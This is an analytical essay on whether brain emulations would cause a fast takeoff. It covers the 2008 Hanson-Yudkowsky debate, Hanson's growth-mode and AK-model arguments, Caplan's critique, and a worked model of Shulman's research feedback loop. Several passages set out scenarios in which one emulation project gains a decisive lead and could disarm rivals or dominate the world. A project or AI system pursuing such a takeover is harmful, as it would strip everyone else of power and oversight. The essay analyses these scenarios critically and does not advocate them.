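# Brain emulation and fast takeoff: is the scenario wishful thinking?

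## What brain emulation and takeoff mean, and how the dispute began

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make machine intelligence by copying a brain instead of designing a mind. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model and run the model. The running copy, which writers call an "emulation", "em", "upload" or "bot", would think and behave much as the scanned person did. No one has yet emulated a human brain.

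Some writers expect the first emulations to set off a takeoff, a very rapid rise in machine intelligence or in economic growth. Critics answer that engineered AI, meaning machine intelligence that people build or train without copying an individual brain, will arrive first. Some add that emulation attracts believers because it lets them hope that humanity will survive. The two sides argued the question in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, during a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

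### From brain to software

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, borrows the word "emulation" from computer science. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. Formally, suppose a system has a state x, receives inputs I and gives outputs O, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates it if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the original if its states also change according to f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains probably fail this strict test, because they are likely to contain chaotic dynamics in which tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer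 standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

The work has three steps. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image every piece finely enough to follow each nerve fibre from one slice to the next. The thinnest fibres measure about 50 nanometres across, and experts at the institute's 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Software would then interpret the images by correcting distortions and gaps, tracing the cells, identifying the synapses and cell types, and estimating the numbers that determine how each component responds. Finally, a large computer would use the resulting database to run a mathematical model of the neurons, moment by moment, with a simulated body and perhaps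 simulated surroundings.

Much of the appeal of that sequence is that it requires no theory of how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that the engineers need only a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another. Suppose the brain binds features into concepts through synchronised oscillations. A correct model of the neurons and their connections will oscillate in the same way, even if nobody on the project knows that the oscillations matter. Sandberg and Bostrom add that emulation does require some functional understanding, since researchers must know which data are relevant and be able to tell whether a model is working, but they claim that the project can succeed with far less than a full explanation of the mind.

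It also depends on what they call scale separation. Engineers can predict the large-scale behaviour of a laser without following each atom, but they have no such shortcut for a turbulent fluid. Emulation is feasible only if the brain resembles the laser, so that a model can leave out everything below a certain level of detail. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed that level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside parts of each cell. Two thought early emulations might have to represent protein complexes as well. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that the project is infeasible because the simulation would have to go down to molecules.

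How accurate an emulation must be depends on the question being asked. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a human, though not a particular one, from one that keeps a particular person's memories and skills, one that can do a human job, one that is conscious, and one that is a continuation of the same person. Predictions about the economy require only the ability to do the job, and they hold that no level up to that one depends on strong metaphysical assumptions. Consciousness and personal survival become important when someone sees emulation as a way for people to live on.

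### What changes when a worker is a file

The owner of an emulation can copy it, run it on faster hardware, pause it, or save its state and restart from there. Hutter observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that once the first virtual mind exists, further copies require only the memory to store them and the computing power to run them. A firm that wants another skilled human engineer has to find or train one, who will think at the ordinary human pace and may leave.

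The difference is clearest in training. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, described a market in which investors pay for one emulation to learn a new programming language and then copy it (Hanson and Yudkowsky). The copies displace millions of emulated programmers who know only the old language. Shulman also imagined a government that regularly restores its emulations from old saved states to stop their loyalties from drifting, and that tests some copies to destruction to learn what the others would do. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that back-up copies could also offer a kind of "digital immortality".

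It is less certain that emulations would run fast than that they could be copied. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in just under nine hours, but only on a fast enough computer. James Miller, the debate's other guest author, guessed that the first emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. He also expected it to be extremely expensive, with the price falling as hardware improved. Once an emulation costs less to run than a skilled worker's wage, computing hardware, rather than births and schooling, limits the supply of skilled labour.

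### Takeoff, and the difference between faster and better

*AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines takeoff as the process by which an artificial general intelligence goes from some threshold, often human level, to a superintelligence able to control the fate of civilisation. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, while a hard takeoff lasts days to months, so one project could gain a decisive lead. The word also covers a large jump in the growth rate of the whole economy, which is closer to what Hanson, an economist, has in mind.

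The speed of takeoff matters to the argument partly because it affects who has time to react. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a slow takeoff, in which people can test weaker systems first and many governments and firms compete over the outcome, with a fast one that comes with little warning.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument in *The Singularity*, reasoning that a machine more intelligent than any human would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design a successor more intelligent than itself, and the successor could do the same. The argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate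 gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers grants that the thesis may fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

A separate argument concerns speed alone. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years as long as humans design the chips, and that machines with human-level ability then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite, though physical limits would stop the process well before that. Chalmers treats this speed explosion as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, though the two would reinforce each other.

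The computer scientist Marcus Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence, noting that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. If someone speeds up a whole virtual world, he argues, its inhabitants will notice only that the world outside has slowed down, while outside observers will no longer be able to follow what is going on. Speeding up one thinker in an unchanged world does help, since the thinker can reflect longer on each observation, but observations then arrive more slowly by the thinker's own clock. An emulated chemist running at a thousand times human speed would wait four subjective months for a three-hour reaction. Adding more minds without making any of them faster leaves each individual's intelligence bounded. A larger society may produce more inventions per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision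 and the quality of the result.

Brain emulation fits awkwardly with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers argues that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains more accurately does not make them more intelligent, whereas a machine-learning method that reached human level would probably allow further improvement. Emulation would let its owners run many minds and, on good enough hardware, run them quickly, but making those minds think better would require something else. Chalmers still expects emulations to shorten the search for more intelligent AI, because fast emulated researchers could work on other kinds of AI and scientists could study and modify the emulated brains.

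Another reason to associate emulation with sudden change is that the technology itself might arrive abruptly. Engineers usually improve a technology they design in small steps. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested that emulation might be an exception, because its makers would in effect copy a finished design from nature. The participant compared this to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's store of nanotechnology, where years of progress in lock-picking yield nothing until the lock opens and everything inside becomes available at once.

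### The debate of November 2008

The roadmap was new when the debate began. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies announced it on 29 October 2008 in *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI*. Hanson had attended the workshop that led to it. On 12 November he opened the exchange with Yudkowsky by asking what would persuade an investor that a small company could improve its own tools fast enough to "take over the world". The bloggers called such a burst "foom". On 22 November Hanson published "Emulations Go Foom", about the kind of machine intelligence he said he understood best. Shulman and Miller published replies dated the same day.

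Hanson expected emulations to bring much faster growth across a competitive economy, with no project getting far enough ahead to rule the rest. Shulman thought the first project with cheap emulations could fill its computers with copies of its best researchers and leave its rivals behind. Miller predicted that the mere expectation of cheap emulations would draw governments into a race. Yudkowsky saw emulations as people in silicon and Hanson's scenario as "just more of the same but faster"; he expected an intelligence explosion to come from minds that rewrite their own software. Tim Tyler, commenting under Hanson's post, argued that engineered minds would take the jobs before emulations were ready, and suspected that the whole scenario was wishful thinking.

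### Four claims in one

Arguments of this kind often treat four separate claims as one: that emulation is possible, that it will arrive before engineered AI, that it will lead to a fast takeoff, and that the result will be good for humanity. Each needs its own support. Someone who thinks emulation is impossible must also deny that it will arrive first, but can still agree about what would follow if emulation did arrive.

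Possibility is the most modest of the four, and some arguments rely only on it. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would count as AI, so there will be AI unless a catastrophe or a decision not to proceed prevents it. He uses emulation to show that a route to AI exists. He does not predict that anyone will take it, and he lists machine learning and artificial evolution among the alternatives. Tyler, though scornful, said he did not plan to dispute that a path to emulation exists.

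He rejected the emulation-first claim. Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to machine intelligence, but his post did not argue for this. Replying to commenters, he explained that the scenario assumed emulation without any other form of machine intelligence, and that other cases would need other posts. So if engineered AI comes first, his economic reasoning about a world of emulations may still be sound, but that world will never arrive.

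A fast takeoff does not follow from emulation coming first either. If Miller is right that early emulations will be slow and very costly, years could pass between the first working copy and any large effect on output. Yudkowsky also doubted that sped-up people amount to an intelligence explosion at all. But when Hanson supposed that engineers could make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run without driving them mad, Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could do that could also upgrade them.

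Shulman, who argued hardest for a fast takeoff, was also among the participants most worried by it. He warned in Hanson and Yudkowsky that emulations could drive wages below what a biological human needs to live, upset the military balance and tempt whoever led the race to disarm everyone else. Hanson thought these fears were overblown, but he also told readers that he was making no ethical claims.

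## Hanson's view: rapid growth shared across an economy

Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", which appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky, is a story about investment. An emulation that costs more to run than any human wage, after allowing for its speed, has little direct commercial value. Exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might therefore gain from spending a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success. Hanson doubted that anyone able to direct a trillion dollars would believe in such a project, because too many smart-looking people make wild claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars.

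Most of these projects would fail within ten years, because few backers tolerate a decade of losses, and later projects would learn from them what not to try. Each project would begin by making its model as faithful to the brain as it could afford, and eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. News of the success would draw enormous investment into the race. Rivals that had chosen very different methods would have to retool before they could copy the winner, but Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. On that basis alone, he estimated that the leader would be not much more than a year ahead.

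The leader's engineers would then try to cut costs by testing many shortcuts, checking that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected them to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily, because the first working model would probably contain far more detail than it needed. Further savings would be harder to find and would come mostly from many small improvements. Sales would begin when an emulation cost substantially less than the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. The first project to sell emulations might not be the one that made the first emulation, and a third might be the first to reach very low costs. Winning regulators' approval and persuading firms to reorganise their work around emulations could take months or years.

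Owners would assign their fastest emulations to the most valuable work, including the design of cheaper emulations and better computer chips. With faster minds, and as many as the hardware could run, the whole world economy would grow faster. Hanson expected growth to settle at a new, faster rate, although within a few years it might speed up again or reach its limits.

### The growth-mode argument

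The post gives no figure for the new growth rate, but Hanson had given one five months earlier in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He divides human history into three eras, each with a roughly constant doubling time. Over about two million years of foraging, the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Each switch took less time than one doubling at the old rate. Hanson wrote that if another switch followed the same pattern, the economy's doubling time would soon fall to between a week and a month.

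An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson expected the new era to last only a year or so before something else changed. By his count, each of the three past eras saw between seven and ten doublings. Ten monthly doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold in ten months.

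The factors of 60 and 250 do not give a range of a week to a month. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. A three-month doubling would still multiply output 16-fold in a year, but that is far less than 4,096-fold. The faster figures are closer to those in an older, more technical paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson fitted two formulas to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One adds four exponential curves. The other uses three curves and joins each pair, x and y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where a higher a makes the switch to the faster curve more abrupt.

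Both formulas fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their forecasts differ. If the next jump resembles one of the earlier ones, the four-curve formula gives a new doubling time of about 18 days to four years, while the three-curve formula, which Hanson preferred, gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The three-curve range is narrow because the formula treats today's 15-year doubling as a halfway stage towards an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. World output has never settled at that pace, and in IEEE Spectrum Hanson described growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady.

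He also tested the formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using each to predict the following century. World output grew 37-fold in that century. The four-curve formula predicted 35-fold growth. His preferred formula predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. His published dates for the switch to fast growth have moved accordingly. The abstract of a June 1998 essay, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, put it roughly a century and a half away. Ten years later he wrote that it was already overdue by one count of doublings and would come around 2075 by another.

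Hanson's data are thin where his argument most depends on them. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has published its own work on long-run growth, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a span. For most of that span, though, his output figures come largely from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred them from population on the ground that income per person had long stayed roughly constant. For the foraging era, Hanson substituted two population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 B.C. The researchers he relied on could not reject steady exponential growth between two million years ago and 10,000 B.C., but this is weaker than positive evidence that growth was steady.

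That leaves two uncertain transitions within human history, and they may not be transitions between separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could produce the same record. Hanson tried a single accelerating curve and found a much worse fit, with an average error of 10% and infinite output in 2004. But four exponentials have eight adjustable parameters in total, while a simple accelerating curve has two or three, so some of the better fit comes from having more parameters. Hanson's confidence also varied. In the 2000 version of his paper, he called a dramatic change within the next century "hard to escape", while in another version of the abstract he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

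Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's method would give a one-month doubling time whether the next great innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He thought this absurd, since the AI would replace the minds that produce innovation and the drugs would barely alter them. Hanson replied in Hanson and Yudkowsky that his estimate averaged over whatever the next innovation turned out to be, and that Yudkowsky's rival theory was new and untested. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that between a quarter and a half. By his own numbers, then, the record of past growth modes can make a sudden acceleration worth taking seriously, but it can't be used to predict the speed to within a factor of ten.

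### What would have to double

Hanson also has a causal argument that does not depend on the foragers. In rich countries about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, so an innovation that replaces human labour affects the whole economy. By comparison, he argued in IEEE Spectrum, even radical nanotechnology would only cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output.

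*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* explains the mechanism with a standard growth model in which output is A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If factories double the machines while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%. If they can make the workers as well, both inputs double and so does output. Output is then proportional to capital, Y = AK, which economists call an AK model. Hanson's post notes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, so an economy that also made its workers in factories could plausibly double every month or so. This reasoning doesn't require the workers to be emulations. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that standard models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour,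 whatever kind of AI makes that possible.

Hanson's earlier estimate of this effect was smaller. In 2008 he estimated that producing workers as quickly as the economy needed them could "double or quadruple" growth rates. He attributed the rest of the increase to falling computer prices and the extra research that faster growth would fund. Going from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month is a 180-fold increase in the growth rate. If copying workers accounts for a factor of four, the other two effects have to contribute a factor of 45.

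Critics of the AK model point out that it depends on what Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls "knife edge" conditions. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in, and if it is above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. This objection applies much less to a short burst of explosive growth than to explosive growth that continues indefinitely. Ignoring wear and tear, ten doublings of capital would only halve the growth rate with an exponent of 0.9, but would cut it by about 90% with an exponent of two-thirds. A burst of the length Hanson describes therefore needs nearly constant returns, but not exactly constant ones.

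Hanson's scenario also needs the physical economy to keep up. He describes an emulation economy that mostly produces the computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication that emulations need to subsist. All of these would have to double about once a month, or the economy would have to use much less of whichever grew slowly for each unit of output. If electricity supply doubled only once a year, for example, each unit of electricity would have to support about 2,000 times as much output by the end of the year.

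In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about such an economy, Hanson supported a one-month doubling time with an example from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took equally long to make, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, copying would take about five weeks. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib in June 2016, called the growth forecast its "single craziest claim". He listed obstacles that the printer example omits, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and location. Humans, working at human speed, would also have to do any crucial task that emulations did badly. Hanson might answer that the economy would take off wherever the rules were friendliest, but Caplan noted that even the friendliest places have many rules, especially for technologies that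 threaten people in power.

Caplan also dismissed the growth-mode argument. He reasoned that almost all fantastic claims are false, so a monthly doubling starts with a probability near zero, and two weak arguments cannot raise it very far. Hanson's old paper contains a reply of sorts, that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls a new mode impossible, but it gives no reason to think one likely, since nobody has counted the fantastic forecasts that failed. The bottlenecks are the stronger objection, because a single slow input can hold back all the others. But Caplan's own forecast goes to the opposite extreme. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate, which would mean growth of about 9% and a doubling time of just under eight years. An economy that doubled every year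 would grow more slowly than Hanson expects but far faster than Caplan thought credible.

### Why Hanson thinks no project takes over

Hanson expects many firms and countries to share in economic growth, however fast it is, mainly because information leaks between them. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argued that life gained a vast lead over non-life, and humans over other animals, because innovations could hardly cross from one to the other. Farmers and industrialists could copy their neighbours, so the first among them gained far smaller leads. He thought the owners of the best emulations might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he expected no larger lead than that. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would leap from near powerlessness to overwhelming power at less than 1%.

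His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

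One failed project cannot show that all such projects fail, and an emulation project would differ from Engelbart's because it could create its own community of builders. Shulman also pointed out that firms and armies often keep technical secrets for months, and sometimes for much longer. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but it leaves open whether they leak fast enough. If one project could double its capabilities every month while its rivals stood still, a one-year lead would amount to twelve doublings, the same factor of 4,096. Hanson's one-year gap is harmless only if the whole economy shares the fast growth and no single project can achieve it first.

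The emulations' character also matters. Shulman assumed that the leader's copied researchers would share its aims and work together. Hanson replied that profit-seeking firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal", and that even twins fight. Caplan's review weakens this reply. Hanson bases his predictions about emulations on how humans usually behave, but he also says that owners will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample. Caplan asked why they would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve their employers. A reader made a similar point in the comments on Econlib, and Hanson answered that control is not always easy, citing how little of it stockholders have over public companies. If Caplan is right, a project could also select for loyalty to itself. But docile workers could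 equally be spread among hundreds of competing firms, so docility helps a would-be ruler only if the leader keeps its emulations within its own project.

Shulman had sketched a feedback loop in which emulated researchers make emulations cheaper to run. In his sharpest exchange with Hanson, he argued that the first project with cheap emulations could do research at a lower cost than anyone who had to hire humans. Hanson called this a "basic economic confusion", because the true cost of using something yourself is its opportunity cost, or what you could have earned by selling or renting it. Suppose an emulation costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $50. A project that keeps it for research gives up $50 an hour, the same amount a rival would pay to hire it. The project has become richer, but anyone else with money can buy the same research. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying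 themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives, whereas conglomerates usually work better when broken up.

Shulman replied in Hanson and Yudkowsky that only the leader would know how to make a cheap emulation, and that selling the technology would give that knowledge away. Waiting to sell would therefore make the asset more valuable, even for a firm that cared only about profit. Yudkowsky observed that many software companies already keep their source code private and sell services instead. Miller agreed with Hanson that a rival could borrow whatever it needed if investors expected it to succeed. Shulman said this would be true only if lenders could count on repayment and governments did not seize the technology.

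Hanson's argument works well once emulations are for rent, because rivals can then hire the same minds at the same price. Before that, rivals can't hire emulated researchers at any price. A leader that keeps its emulations secret loses revenue, but for a time it alone has such researchers. The opportunity cost would make hoarding expensive, but whether it would be worthwhile depends on how much those researchers could achieve before rivals caught up.

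## Shulman's view: one project could pull far ahead

Carl Shulman thought the leading project's copied researchers could achieve a great deal before rivals caught up. His *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a reply to Hanson, keeps much of Hanson's story. In both accounts, a billion-dollar project employs thousands of scientists and engineers of very mixed ability, who learn on the job and eventually build a working emulation. The project then looks for cheaper ways to run it. The two accounts diverge when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire.

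### When hardware replaces expertise

Until the project can emulate a human brain, it depends on scarce experts who need time to learn its design. Afterwards it can run a copy of one of its own engineers, who already knows the design. If the copy has to learn a new field, the project can run it at high speed until it has caught up, and then duplicate it. Shulman concluded that computing hardware would replace the supply of experts as the limit on progress.

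The project would gain more from a larger supply of experts than from cheaper labor. Suppose a skilled engineer earns $100,000 a year and an emulation costs only slightly less to run. A million emulations would then need nearly $100 billion of computing a year, but nobody could hire a million human experts in emulation design, because they do not exist. Shulman expected that a government could give the project its country's server farms and immediately run many millions of copies at ordinary human speed. The copies would outnumber all the world's AI researchers and neuroscientists, and their average ability would be higher, because the project would copy its best people.

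The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* rejects the cost comparison behind this argument, saying that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If so, the project would do better to use AI than emulated engineers, even though emulated engineers are cheaper than human ones. Shulman's argument therefore needs the assumption, which Hanson made explicit, that emulation arrives without other forms of machine intelligence.

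### Knowledge that speeds up its own growth

Shulman described the feedback loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing available to the project, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. A commenter found the passage hard to interpret and asked for equations. The main one is

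ds/dt = h × e(s)

Knowledge grows each year by the number of researchers at work, which equals the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency. Better designs raise the efficiency, so the same machines can run more researchers, who improve the designs further.

Shulman left the function e(s) open. A convenient choice is e = e₀(s/s₀)^p, where s₀ and e₀ are the values at the start and p measures the returns to research. If p is 0.5, doubling the stock of knowledge raises efficiency by about 41%. If p is 1, efficiency doubles as well, and if p is 2, it quadruples. It also helps to define T = s₀/(h × e₀), the time the starting workforce would need to repeat all the research done so far if it never became more efficient. The solution is

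s/s₀ = [1 + (1 − p)t/T]^(1/(1 − p)) when p is not 1, and s/s₀ = exp(t/T) when p = 1.

When p is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. At p = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before. When p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, the doublings get shorter and the formula reaches infinity at time T/(p − 1), so some limit outside the equation must intervene first.

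Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project has spent 10,000 researcher-years (5,000 people working for two years) and can now run one million emulated researchers. T is then a hundredth of a year, or 3.65 days. The table shows how long it would take to make emulations ten times as efficient with this workforce, with one running on a tenth of the hardware, and with the 5,000 humans alone.

| Returns to research | One million emulated researchers at the start | 100,000 emulated researchers at the start | 5,000 humans |
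|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 66 days | 657 days | 198 years |
| p = 1 | 8.4 days | 84 days | 18 years |
| p = 2 | 2.5 days | 25 days | 4.3 years |

Even with p at 0.5, where progress keeps slowing down, the emulations do in about two months what would take the human staff almost two centuries. Most of this speedup comes from having more researchers. Going from 5,000 to a million multiplies the research effort by 200 before any feedback begins, and the feedback then shortens the work by a further factor of three to six. Shulman's case for a sudden jump is therefore stronger than his case for a runaway loop, but it assumes that a million researchers can work at once without getting in each other's way.

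The returns to research matter much more for larger gains. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude. For a thousandfold gain, a million emulated researchers would need about three and a half days at p = 2 and 25 days at p = 1, but 20 years at p = 0.5. Shulman gave no estimate of p. He noted that thousands of humans would still be making substantial progress when emulations became cheap enough to replace them, but this shows only that p is above zero.

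An observer could estimate p before the takeoff by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of accumulated effort. In the example, a year's work by 5,000 people raises the stock from 10,000 researcher-years to 15,000. If efficiency doubled over that year, p would be about 1.7, and if it rose by 22%, p would be 0.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply similar reasoning to engineered AI. In their model, AI improves AI software while computing power stays fixed, and progress accelerates only if a quantity they call r exceeds 1. Their r equals p if adding researchers in parallel and keeping computing power for experiments fixed cause no losses. Using data on research effort and software improvement, adjusted by judgement, they put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

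If emulation research had returns in the same range, a million emulated researchers would need between about one day and six months for the tenfold gain, and about six days at the median. But the estimates come from a different technology, and Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Their model also caps progress, because each doubling of software lowers r by a fixed amount until r reaches zero and no further improvement is possible.

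One reason to expect a limit on rapid progress is specific to emulation. Hanson expected the large early efficiency gains to come from removing surplus detail from the first model, which a project can do only once. Returns might therefore be high at first and then fall sharply, so a burst of progress would be possible but would not continue indefinitely.

### Why more hardware is not enough

Shulman also claimed that the amount of hardware decides whether the loop fizzles or explodes. With a small base, he wrote, diminishing returns may swallow each improvement, while with a large one "positive feedback causes an intelligence explosion". His own equation does not support this. It can be rearranged to give the time needed to get from s₀ to any later stock of knowledge S:

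t = (1/h) × ∫ ds/e(s), integrated from s₀ to S.

The integral does not contain h, so ten times the hardware gets the project to every stage in a tenth of the time, whatever the function e(s) is. The pattern of progress stays the same. If each doubling takes longer than the last on a small hardware base, it does on a large one too.

The mistake is easy to make because a software improvement adds more researchers to a larger workforce. A 10% gain in efficiency adds 100,000 researchers to a workforce of a million and 100 to a workforce of a thousand, but in both cases research speeds up by 10%. Shulman also wrote that steady doubling would require a different e(s) for each value of h, which is true if the doubling time is fixed in advance. To double every year, for example, e must equal 0.69 × s/h, which depends on h. But any e proportional to s gives steady doubling on any amount of hardware,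 and more hardware only shortens the doubling time.

Hardware can turn slow progress into an explosion only if the model includes something else, such as a fixed contribution from human researchers, m, so that ds/dt = m + h × e(s). Suppose p = 1 and there are 5,000 humans. If the project can run only 500 emulated researchers at first, knowledge initially grows by 55% a year, mostly through human work. After 12 years, when knowledge has grown tenfold, its growth rate has dropped to 10%, because the humans add the same amount each year to an ever larger stock. With a million emulated researchers, the human contribution hardly matters, and knowledge doubles every two and a half days. This is close to the contrast Shulman described between self-improvement that slows "to a crawl" and a sudden burst.

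A deadline, such as a rival's arrival, would also be enough. Suppose p is 0.5 and a rival is one year behind. If the leader starts with a million emulated researchers, it can make its emulations 51 times as efficient before the rival arrives. With a tenth of the hardware, it can make them only six times as efficient. The two curves have the same shape, but the leader with more hardware has a much larger advantage when the rival arrives. Much of Shulman's argument survives in this form, but it then depends on how much hardware the leader can get and how much time it has, which he and his critics argued about.

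### Where the hardware would come from

A government could assign computing capacity to the project. Shulman expected a private firm to have a harder time, and the likely costs support his view. At $100,000 a year for each emulated researcher, a billion dollars would buy 10,000 researcher-years. That is enough for the project in the example to double its stock of knowledge, but far less than a million researchers working all year. He suggested that the firm could earn more by selling music, books, games and other work over the internet without giving customers access to the emulations. It might also get computing time from a few wealthy backers, which would lower its costs and leave more of its income for research.

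This would change the model, since h would no longer be fixed. If the project could expand its hardware in proportion to its efficiency, ds/dt would grow as s^(2p) instead of s^p, and progress would accelerate whenever p was above 0.5. But the project would have to find customers and machines fast enough to keep up, which in the faster cases would mean within days or weeks.

Renting hardware is quicker than building it. Miller, in his own post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, calculated that a group with $300 million should rent computing rather than spend the money on a computer. If it needed only a thousand hours of computing to show that its emulation worked, it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times. Under LessWrong's 2012 rerun of Shulman's post, a commenter thought it obvious that emulations would run on rented hardware. Another replied that this depended on whether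 they needed custom hardware, as cutting-edge computation often does. Rentable hardware would help a leader expand quickly, but rivals could rent it too. Custom machines would take longer to obtain, and large orders for them would be hard to hide.

Shulman thought that once a government learned that a firm had a cheap emulation, it would probably take the technology under national security law and carry out the expansion itself. In the comments he said that governments were less likely to let private firms develop emulation without control than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson rejected the comparison, arguing that nuclear weapons are good only for war, while emulations would displace competitors by lowering costs, as most new technology does. He expected firms and nations to adopt them for the profit.

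Hanson's later post "Total Tech Wars" in Hanson and Yudkowsky partly undermines this answer. He wrote that governments have wasted money on many projects because they believed their region had to win some technological race, and that they overestimate the advantage of moving first. If governments often make that mistake, they may well seize an emulation project, whether or not the lead is worth having.

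### Could the leader stay ahead?

Hanson objected that a project using its own emulations gives up the rent they could earn. In the example, the tenfold gain uses 990,000 researcher-years at p = 0.5, 90,000 at p = 1 and about 21,600 at p = 2. If emulated researchers rent for $100,000 a year, the full cost, including computing, is $99 billion, $9 billion or $2.2 billion respectively. Hanson thought the leader might make many trillions of dollars in extra profits, although he expected fierce competition. If the research secured even a modest share of that, a profit-seeking leader could find it worthwhile to delay sales and use its emulations for research, even when returns diminish. Waiting might cost even less, since Hanson expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept the product. But he also thought the revenue from early sales would be hard to resist, even at the risk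 of leaks.

Yudkowsky thought a leader would have an advantage because it got its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". The opportunity cost objection to this holds only once emulations can be rented. Before then, the capital that Miller thought a promising rival could raise does not close the gap, because in the model's terms it can buy h but not the leader's s or e. A rival whose design is one-tenth as efficient therefore needs ten times the hardware to run the same number of researchers.

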